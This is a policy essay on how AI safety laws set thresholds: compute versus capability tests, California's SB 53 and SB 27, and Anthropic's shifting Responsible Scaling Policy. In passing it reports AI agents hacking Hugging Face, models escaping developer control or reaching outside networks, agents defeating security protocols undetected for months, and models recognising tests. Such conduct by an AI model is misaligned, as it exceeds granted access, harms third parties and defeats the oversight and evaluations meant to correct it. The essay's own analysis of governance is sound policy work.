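The proposal leaves out small companies with dangerous models, and adjusting the dollar figure can't fully solve that. AB 1, which according to Mowshowitz also moves the compute threshold to 10^25, sets its spending test at $100 million. That is a tenth of Anthropic's figure, but it would still pay for about 30 runs of 10^25 at the 2027 price, so a company could afford several and stay well below the limit. If the legislature cut the figure to $3 million to cover every company that could pay for one such run, it would again be regulating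 most of the companies that the size condition was meant to spare.

A law can compromise by requiring any developer that meets either condition to notify the state and answer its questions, and requiring only those that meet both to write safety frameworks and pay for audits. SB 53 partly does this, because a developer with a model above 10^26 operations has the lighter duties whatever its revenue. But a company with billions in revenue and no such model has no duties under the law.

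## Thresholds tied to capabilities, including ones not yet seen

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Training compute, distance from the frontier and a developer's budget are all proxies for such abilities. If the law bases the threshold on the ability itself, better training methods can't make the threshold too high. It covers a model that can help make the weapon and excludes one that can't, even if the first was trained with 10^24 FLOP and the second with 10^27.

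Governor Newsom suggested something similar when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether the state should set computation and cost aside and "evaluate the system's actual risks". That would account for gains in efficiency, but someone would still have to find out what each model can do.

### From a harm to a duty

Writing a capability threshold means naming a harm, stating the ability that would enable it, choosing tests for that ability, setting a passing mark and attaching a duty. Anthropic (2023) did all of this in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, for one danger, a model that copies itself and survives without human help. The version now in force (Anthropic, 2026) is much less specific about tests.

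| Decision | Self-replication, 2023 policy | Known types of chemical and biological weapons, 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A model escapes its developer's control and causes a catastrophe | Someone uses a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Ability | Early signs that the model can replicate on its own | Significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree |
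| Tests | A list of tasks in an appendix | Not fixed in advance |
| Passing mark | 50% success across the tasks | None; the company judges the evidence |
| Duty | Protect the weights from most thieves; release only after expert testers find no risk of catastrophe | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the present ones |

Test results may not show whether a model has reached a numerical passing mark. Suppose the mark is 50% and a model succeeds in 45 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could easily be above 50%. Better prompting or a little extra training might also raise its score.

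Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as over a capability threshold if further work costing less than 1% of its training budget would get it there. The company also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its models and the threshold, and tested again after each fourfold increase. If a model had the full buffer at its last test and its effective compute then grew fourfold, it would still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

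In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure, but it kept the fourfold interval. Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) says that the tests in one area were never designed to establish the buffer.

Whoever sets the threshold must also say what the model's help is compared with. In 2023, Anthropic compared it with search engines and textbooks. For its current threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is deliberately old, and it reveals gradual increases in risk that comparing each model with its predecessor would hide. If each generation of models made an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last, no single increase would look dramatic, but four would double the risk (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07).

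### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

California and the EU leave most decisions about capability thresholds to developers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines the harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident involving a weapon the model helped make, but the developer chooses the capabilities, tests, thresholds and safeguards.

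Those choices have some legal force. The developer must follow the framework it publishes, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. A company that ignored its own threshold could therefore face a penalty. But the text gives the state no power to reject a threshold as too high. A company can comply whether it tightens its safeguards once a model can help a biology student or only once a model can replace a team of weapons scientists.

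SB 53 also lets a developer set several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require more than one. A company with only one threshold would have nothing written down about further dangers once its models had passed it.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. These duties cover four risks, as listed by the Center for Data Innovation: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

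Suppose a provider's best model can help a chemistry graduate but can't replace a specialist. The provider would now describe a tier for models that can replace one, and might estimate a 50% chance of reaching it by the middle of 2027. The European Commission could then ask in 2026 which safeguards will be ready. This threshold is fully prospective, although the provider still writes both the tier and the forecast. Anthropic set itself a similar rule in 2023, and its experience shows that such rules are hard to keep.

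### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It defined ASL-3 in advance but left ASL-4 open, because a definition written that early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Instead, it committed to defining the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and the tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model. It also committed to pausing if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

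This was a sensible plan because the company would make each decision when it knew more than in 2023 but before it had a model that depended on the answer. It also expected the ASL-3 requirements to start mattering within a year or two, which was about right.

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy redefined an AI Safety Level (ASL) from a class of models to a set of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them. Anthropic turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had listed in 2023 required ASL-3 safeguards. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

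Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on March 31, 2025, described two abilities beyond those that called for ASL-3 safeguards: substantially helping a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, and dramatically speeding up AI development. Anthropic expected the weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to explain "in a future update". The same version dropped the company's 2023 promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels.

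Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not met its earlier promise. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF, but not on the web page that listed the versions.

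Anthropic has a partial defence. It had described the next level's abilities before the release, though probably not before much of the training, and it never determined that Opus 4 was definitely past the lower threshold. But the 2023 promise was about tests, and Anthropic had not set any for the next level or defined its safeguards. Its policy required a follow-up assessment to confirm that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection. If the assessment had found that it did, the company would have had no published standard to apply.

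The lower of the two thresholds for AI research covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0. The timing looks bad, although a company does need to replace a threshold it can no longer assess.

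Version 3.0 also removed the references to ASL-4 standards, which Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* had never been clearly defined. The company dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that pausing alone would only let less careful developers take the lead. It also turned several stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but came to see it more favourably, partly because they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

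### A threshold met in advance

The new threshold for AI research covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. Anthropic gives an example of doubling. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Double the pace means two normal years of progress in one:

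9 × 9 = 81-fold growth

The company has had to clarify this threshold twice. In April it said the threshold refers to the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

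The July wording took effect on the 8th. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the evaluator METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR used figures from the company's unredacted risk report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. No measurement of research progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so whether Anthropic had met the threshold was largely a matter of judgement.

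On November 10, in a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

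Developers rarely declare a threshold met before they have observed a model that meets it. Doing so lets safety work start earlier, which is the purpose of a prospective threshold, but it also makes the decision almost impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the company kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts.

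Anthropic attached duties to this threshold, including detailed logs of all critical AI development work, ambitious security research and an outside review of its risk report. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on November 30 the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause does not cover development. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on December 2.

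Anthropic wrote down what the next dangerous ability would be before it released a model that might have it, but it didn't settle in advance how to recognise that ability. For the level above ASL-3, it never finished deciding what to do. Legislators who rely on company thresholds should probably expect the same pattern elsewhere. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have since done so.

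### Why capability tests can lag too

Tests cover dangers that someone has already thought of. In 2025, Anthropic kept cyber operations on a list of capabilities to watch, but set no threshold for them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped them in February 2026, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have thought these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. Five months later, two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Nobody died, so Anthropic's judgement may still be right by its own standard, but cyberattacks by AI models soon became a leading concern in California. The state's SB 53 lists them by name, which is one advantage of having a legislature choose the harms.

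Tests also stop being useful as models improve. Under its 2025 policy, to rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic first checked whether it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails these tasks can't do a researcher's job, so a failure rules out the capability with little effort. A pass is only weak evidence that the model can do the job, because the job involves much more than a series of short tasks. Once models can pass the test, the developer needs a harder one at short notice.

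Capability test results arrive after most or all of the training, when a thief could already steal the model. They can also understate what the model can do. In its 2024 review of its own testing, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques that users would apply within days of a release, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Testing an earlier model doesn't fully solve the problem, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

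A threshold on the pace of research is triggered even later, because a trend shows up only after several models. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged in a November 2 filing that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

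A company has a reason to delay declaring that its model has crossed a threshold, because it pays for the safeguards that follow. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy, according to Williams and Freund. The same incentive applies under SB 53, where the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Training compute thresholds are less prone to this problem because they leave much less room for interpretation.

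### Achiam, Shavit and the cost of testing everyone

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised a standard based on training FLOP. Yo Shavit, who in 2023 had proposed a method for verifying limits on training compute, defended FLOP limits, arguing that they protect smaller models.

Achiam's case has become stronger since Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms because every cluster big enough to make dangerous use of them would be monitored. If a frontier model needs much less compute than expected, an unmonitored cluster may be big enough.

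Shavit argues that without a compute limit, a developer would have to run tests to know that its model is below a capability threshold, whereas the training plan alone is enough to tell whether a model is below 10^25 FLOP. Transformer made the same argument in 2024, warning that a law based only on capabilities would require thousands of tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

Suppose a proper set of tests costs $500,000 and developers release 1,000 general-purpose models a year. Testing all of them would cost $500 million, and a firm that spent $300,000 on training would pay more for the tests than for the model. If the law required tests only for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, testing would cost $24 million in 2028, based on the median forecast of 48 new models above that threshold that year.

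A FLOP limit protects small developers only if it stays above the compute they use for training, and Sacks doubts that the proposed 10^25 threshold will. He could be right about that number even if Shavit is right to defend FLOP limits in general.

Achiam and Shavit are also addressing different decisions. Compute is an easy way to decide whether someone should check a model for danger, even though it is a poor way to decide whether the model is dangerous.

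### Compute first, capability tests second

A two-step law uses a compute threshold to select models for capability testing, then uses the test results to determine what further rules apply. Heim and Koessler recommended this in 2024, and Transformer set out a version in which the government would require tests for every model above a compute threshold but restrict only those the tests showed to be dangerous. If one generation of models proved harmless, the government would raise the threshold for the next. SB 53 already has roughly this structure, because its company-written capability thresholds apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

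The second step can't recover what the first one misses. Suppose the filter sends 70% of dangerous models to testing and the tests recognise 80% of those. The law then catches

0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

of the dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise this to only 70%. A capability threshold behind an outdated compute threshold is therefore outdated too. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could have any ability at all without its developer having to compare it with a capability threshold.

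The filter should therefore be low, which is feasible because it triggers only testing. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 34 new models pass 10^26 FLOP in 2028 and about 48 pass 10^25. Lowering the filter to 10^25, as AB 1 would do in California, would add about 14 models to that year's testing. The real number is probably higher, since the forecast came before Anthropic's disclosure and efficient developers may release many models between the two thresholds. But even 50 extra sets of tests would cost $25 million at the price assumed above, which the industry could easily afford, though small firms might need help with the cost.

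A filter can also follow improvements in methods. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for full testing when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, as judged by automated tests, or when six months of other improvements had built up. At ninefold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months (log 4 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.63 years). If progress became twice as fast, with 81-fold growth a year, it would take less than four months, so the tests would come twice as often without anyone revising the rule. A regulator could copy this, but it would need to compare models from different companies, and there is no accepted unit of effective compute.

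Pretraining loss might also serve as a filter. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A limit on loss would catch many of the efficiency gains that a limit on compute misses, because better pretraining methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same. Researchers can also use loss to forecast a model's strength before training finishes. However, Kaplan sees drawbacks to using loss as a limit, and it does not account for reinforcement learning.

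Any filter will miss some dangerous models. According to Transformer, various versions of SB 1047 also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models at the compute threshold. Transformer fairly calls this clause "a bit of a fudge", since developers can't be sure in advance whether it applies. It could still work as a backstop if a public agency ran cheap automated tests on released models and notified the developers of any that did unexpectedly well. This would be too late for models with downloadable weights, but developers could still act in time on models that users access through the company's own service.

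Some duties, such as securing the weights against theft, are needed before the tests, so they should apply from the compute filter onwards, along with notification and the testing itself. Limits on release can depend on the results. Transformer would impose no restrictions before the tests, which makes sense for release but leaves the model exposed during training.

The remaining decision is who sets the passing mark. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 proposal for a capability-based federal definition would have an agency do this, consulting industry and updating the definition regularly. This would take the decision away from the companies that a positive result would burden. Developers would still need a filter to know whose models to test. An agency can also leave a definition unchanged for years, as the European Commission has done with its compute threshold, so the process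 would need a deadline.

Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety case for their models and whether that case is adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and calls for a federal law requiring testing and auditing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Evaluators with employee-like access could see the training plan, the partly trained model and the internal forecasts, so they could ask about a capability before any test detected it. They could also check a claim like Anthropic's in November that it had met a threshold based on models it had not yet built.

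## Whether law should act ahead of the evidence

A forward-looking threshold puts duties on developers before anyone has shown that their models are dangerous, and some of those duties will prove unnecessary. People who want to wait and people who want to act now mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how serious a mistake in either direction would be.

Lawmakers deciding when to regulate AI face what the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls an "evidence dilemma". A safeguard they impose early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared, or it may be too late for any safeguard to work. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) base their advice to the state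 on this dilemma. Governor Newsom requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

### The case for waiting

Critics of early legislation argue that it locks in the wrong measure, burdens harmless work and is hard to undo. Dean Ball argued much of this in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. A year later, he and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models.

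Ball starts from an idea in James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, that governments impose simple measures on a complicated world so that they can administer it. After the French Revolution, for example, France replaced its many local units with standard ones such as the kilogram. Compute thresholds simplify AI in a similar way, but Ball thinks they are a poor choice because compute is a cost. American banking law regulates banks more heavily when they hold more capital. This distorts some decisions, but banks still want to grow. AI developers want to use less compute even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

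Ball was right about the direction of change, since developers have kept finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. But a light duty adds very little to their incentive to do so. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so a developer that halves its compute saves $35 million. Also escaping a reporting duty that costs $200,000 would increase that saving by less than 1%. Escaping audits that cost $10 million would increase it by more than a quarter, so the objection matters more for heavy duties.

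Lawmakers also have to compare compute with other measures. Transformer considers the number of users, a model's "demonstrated impact" and the money spent on it, and argues that all track performance less well than training compute. Many of these measures become known only after release, which is too late for a law meant to prevent the first disaster.

Ball thinks the burden of a compute threshold depends on whether the legislature keeps raising it. If the threshold rises to match the frontier, the law would cover only the largest companies, which in his view already take safety seriously and test their models thoroughly. If it stays at about 10^26, the law would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight, though advanced AI had caused no obvious harm.

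The first half of that argument has become less convincing. After two of its models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in December that basic safety practices exist but "companies largely are not doing them" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The second half remains more convincing, though a condition on company size removes much of the burden on small firms.

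Advocates of early action accept that laws are hard to undo. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53, warn that a premature response "risks entrenching ineffective policies". But the difficulty depends on the type of law. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, while Congress took 38 years to fix the Delaney Clause. Bommasani and colleagues argue for acting early because technical choices are hard to undo too. The choices made by the internet's designers persisted after new risks appeared, and companies may similarly build AI products around the absence of safeguards that would have been cheap to include at the start.

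Ball's conclusion is milder than his essay's title. He would stop using compute to trigger model regulation, but he accepts reporting requirements at the frontier to give policymakers "some peace of mind". He would also amend existing laws where AI exposes gaps, and have government agencies speed up voluntary testing standards. He later served on the advisory group for Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53. The two sides are therefore closer on light duties than they appear from their slogans.

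Existing law also offers some recourse. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, but Attorney General Bonta still sued the company in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor the models. A lawsuit may be an adequate response to a hack, but it would be a poor response to an epidemic.

### The case for acting early

Advocates of early action argue that capabilities change faster than law, that some possible harms are irreversible, and that a false alarm imposes little burden when the duty it triggers is light.

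After Newsom's veto, the evidence of AI risk changed faster than the law. Bommasani and colleagues record that in late February 2025, OpenAI rated its latest system a medium risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. In April, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards. The California report itself had to change between its March draft and its final version in June because the evidence had grown. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026.

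A sceptic can reply that these warnings came from the companies' own tests, and that Anthropic had only failed to rule out the danger. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. They also report that, given the same evidence, some experts expect society-wide harm within months and others think it is decades away.

Simulations and adversarial tests can justify acting before harm is observed, but with much less confidence than we have in predicting the effects of a nuclear weapon. Proponents of early action draw that comparison, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. But physicists can calculate those effects from a well-tested theory, and no comparable theory predicts what the next AI model will be able to do.

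Irreversibility is a good reason to give a harm extra weight, but it doesn't show that the harm is likely. Without some limit, irreversibility would justify almost any rule against any imaginable catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues suggest concentrating on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from older technology such as search engines. If one would-be attacker in 1,000 succeeds with a search engine and one in 900 succeeds with a model, the model adds one success for every 9,000 would-be attackers. Lawmakers should weigh that increase, however frightening the attack is.

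The argument about light duties is probably the most persuasive, because a legislature that waits for evidence depends on companies that hold much of it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should check industry claims independently, and they cite the energy industry, whose internal documents described the risks of climate change. Ziosi and colleagues likewise see SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. In their account, the law's first purpose is to produce evidence: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check their claims, and legislators use the results to write better laws later.

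The two reports are not independent of each other. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, and has since joined Anthropic.

SB 53 also did badly as a source of evidence in its first serious test, because its definition of a reportable incident left out the Hugging Face hack. Critics of early legislation can fairly say that legislators defined incidents before they knew what they would look like, and got the definition wrong. Advocates can reply that a broader definition would have added little burden, since the duty was only to file a report.

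### What each kind of mistake costs

The right threshold depends on the duty it triggers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a dangerous model causes $5 billion of harm on average if regulators miss it. Banning its release would prevent all of that harm, but banning a harmless model would waste $500 million. A reporting duty would cost the developer of a harmless model $200,000. It would prevent a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model, or $500 million, because officials would receive a warning and sometimes act in time.

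A duty is worth imposing on a model if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, B is the harm the duty prevents if it is, and C is the cost of the duty if it isn't. The two sides are equal when p = C ÷ (B + C). For the reporting duty, that is 0.04%, or about one model in 2,500. For the ban, it is about 9%, or one in 11.

Suppose also that larger models are more likely to be dangerous. The table gives the expected cost and benefit per model, in millions of dollars.

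| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of danger | Report: wasted cost | Report: harm prevented | Ban: wasted cost | Ban: harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 1 | 499 | 10 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 2% | 0.2 | 10 | 490 | 100 |
| Above 10^27 | 20% | 0.16 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

The best threshold is 10^25 for the reporting duty and 10^27 for the ban. A legislature that used 10^25 for both would ban hundreds of harmless models for every dangerous one in the second row. If it used 10^27 for both, it would lose a warning system that imposes very little burden.

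Estimates of danger could easily be ten times too high. If they were, a reporting duty covering 40 models a year between 10^25 and 10^26 would cost about $8 million and prevent $4 million of harm, a net loss of $4 million. A ban on five models a year above 10^27 would cost $2.45 billion and prevent $500 million of harm, a net loss of nearly $2 billion, which is almost 500 times as large.

This is what advocates mean when they say that a light duty makes false alarms cheap. In the second row, though, reporting is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 2% of the harm. If the regulator has no staff to read the reports and act on them, reporting prevents none of the harm, and even a $200,000 duty wastes money.

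The result also depends heavily on the assumed harm. If the harm is $5 trillion instead of $5 billion, a ban would roughly pay for itself even between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, where only one model in 10,000 is dangerous. Critics are right to worry that someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify banning almost anything, and that nobody has good data to challenge the assumption.

A legislature can often do better by testing models before it decides whether to ban them. Suppose exactly one of the five models above 10^27 is dangerous. Banning all five prevents $5 billion of harm and wastes $2 billion, for a net gain of $3 billion. Suppose also that tests cost $1 million per model, detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and never flag a harmless one. If the state bans only models that fail, the expected gain is almost $4 billion.

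But if the dangerous model would cause $20 billion of harm, banning all five gains $18 billion and testing first gains $16 billion. The two policies gain the same amount when the harm is about $10 billion. Below that, testing first gains more. Above it, banning gains more because the tests miss too much. Much of the disagreement about acting early is about whether the real harm would be above or below such a break-even point.

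### Rules that change often

A threshold that officials can easily change is easier to correct but harder for developers to plan around. A developer may spend nine months preparing, training and testing a model. If the state can revise its threshold every quarter, the rules could change three times during that work. The developer might then have to add audits or security measures that it would have built into the project from the start had it known they would be required.

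A broad power to change a threshold also makes favouritism easier. Suppose three developers have trained models with 2 × 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations. An official who raises the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 exempts the first two and leaves the third covered. With so few companies near the threshold, an official who sets the number is close to choosing which companies the law covers.

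Notice periods deal with part of the planning problem, but the technology keeps changing while they run. At the eight-month halving time, a threshold that was right when announced is 1.7 times too high after six months' notice. The agency can allow for this by choosing a number that will be right when the threshold takes effect. If it thinks 10^25 is right today, it should announce about 6 × 10^24. It can skip the notice period when it raises a threshold.

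Published criteria limit favouritism because officials must justify changes to a threshold by standards set beforehand. For example, an agency could commit to lowering its threshold if a model below the line passed a named test for dangerous capabilities. Developers could then anticipate the change, and a court could check whether the agency had followed its own rule. But criteria can go out of date just as thresholds do, and every required finding takes staff time that a busy regulator may not have.

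Fixed review dates let developers know how long a threshold will hold. They also give companies a date to lobby around, as California's biennial reviews of its zero-emission mandate did, and they prevent the agency from changing the threshold if something alarming happens between reviews. An emergency exception would solve the second problem, provided the law defines an emergency narrowly enough. Alternatively, the law could apply the threshold in force on the day training begins, which would give each project complete certainty and delay the regulator by only a few months.

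Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislatures provide for replacing a measure as well as updating its value. A company that has built its records around training compute can adjust to a new compute threshold quickly, but it may need a year to start measuring something else, so a change of measure deserves much longer notice.

A fixed number is still less stable than it looks. Developers have known which training runs the 10^26 threshold covers, but the capabilities of the models above it have changed every year, and the public has had very little certainty about what the law protects it from.

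### Newsom's veto and his 2026 order

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether computation and cost should decide which models to regulate. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so that objection can't have been decisive on its own. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, and a rough threshold is easier to accept for that kind of requirement.

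In September 2026, two years after the veto, Newsom asked for stronger rules. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products. It also cites AI agents that defeated their companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order asked the Government Operations Agency to assess changes including a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outside experts continuing to check its effectiveness. The bill Newsom vetoed had also included a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

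Someone who favours waiting can defend this sequence. Newsom declined to impose a heavy legal duty when the danger was hypothetical, signed a bill imposing a light one, and asked for heavier ones once incidents had occurred. Nobody is known to have died in the meantime. The agency needed only two months to produce its recommendations.

An advocate of early action would answer that California was lucky that the first harm was a hack, from which Hugging Face could recover. The state might not get a second chance after a biological weapons attack. But it is far from clear that SB 1047's kill switch would have prevented the incidents of 2026. A developer has to notice that a model is out of control before shutting it down, and some of these agents went unnoticed for months.

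The order's deadlines are a better argument for early action. California had only just passed a law to certify independent organisations that check AI models. Even with Newsom's instruction to hurry, the agency has until May 1, 2027, to publish the application requirements. The kill switch and the other checks that Newsom asked about depend on these organisations. Whatever the eventual rules say, a state needs time to find, certify and train people to do this work, and California could have started in 2024 without restricting any models.

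Under the order, the agency also had to consider a retrospective definition, one that would widen the incidents companies must report to include "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". The European Commission arrived at its 10^25 threshold in much the same way. The phrase "a range of loss-of-control incidents" leaves room for something broader, and a legislature would be wise to use that room, because the next serious incident may be nothing like the hack of Hugging Face.

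Newsom's change of mind is weak evidence about which side is right. Kuang describes him as a likely presidential contender responding to growing public alarm, and a politician in that position might have acted whether or not the facts justified it.

### SB 27

Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would act early by imposing a much heavier duty. Becker says that AI is "moving too fast" and that competition makes developers skip safety checks. According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill's cap on research compute would cover training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill would also make a very large developer wait for a set period before using a new model internally to automate frontier research.

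The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank. Suppose research is capped at 50% of compute, and a laboratory uses 700 of its 1,000 units for research. It must cut research to 500 units, or add 400 units for customers and other work so that 700 is half of the total. If it later doubles its total compute, it can also double its research. A fixed percentage slows a developer once but doesn't stop its research from growing, which is one reason to let officials keep adjusting the percentage. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust it every quarter, and from July 2027 it could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

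These are broad powers for an office best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, though the bill includes some limits. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options before acting. Quarterly changes would still make planning difficult, especially for a laboratory that has signed contracts for computing power years ahead.

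Acting ahead of the evidence could also do great harm. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", provide a year or so for safety research and for negotiating a longer slowdown. That would delay the benefits of better models in medicine and other fields by the same amount of time, and Bommasani and colleagues expect those benefits could be transformative. Some of the harm from delay could be irreversible too, because patients could die waiting for a treatment.

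Supporters answer that the danger is now close enough to justify the cost. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers all fall in 2027, and they worry that the bill will do too little, too late. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but would not have a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply such a law badly or too aggressively. He doesn't say this risk has gone away, but he has raised his estimate of the danger from AI, which means a higher p in the cost example. People who don't share that estimate have little reason to accept his conclusion. Some who welcome tougher rules also have doubts. Mowshowitz notes that the AI commentator known as Roon worries about caps based on a share of compute.

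The bill's supporters have found some of the faults that Ball would expect. The cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and officials' power to adjust the limits would not by itself correct that threshold. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies will do their research with smaller models, because a new model below 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat the older, larger ones that the waiting period would allow. They want the exemption for smaller models removed or revised. They also object that each developer could choose how to count its operations, and that independent checks of reported figures would not be mandatory until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

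The cap and the waiting period would start on April 1, 2027. To meet that date, the Legislature would have to fill in both blanks and pass the bill within three months of starting its session in January, probably with an urgency clause.
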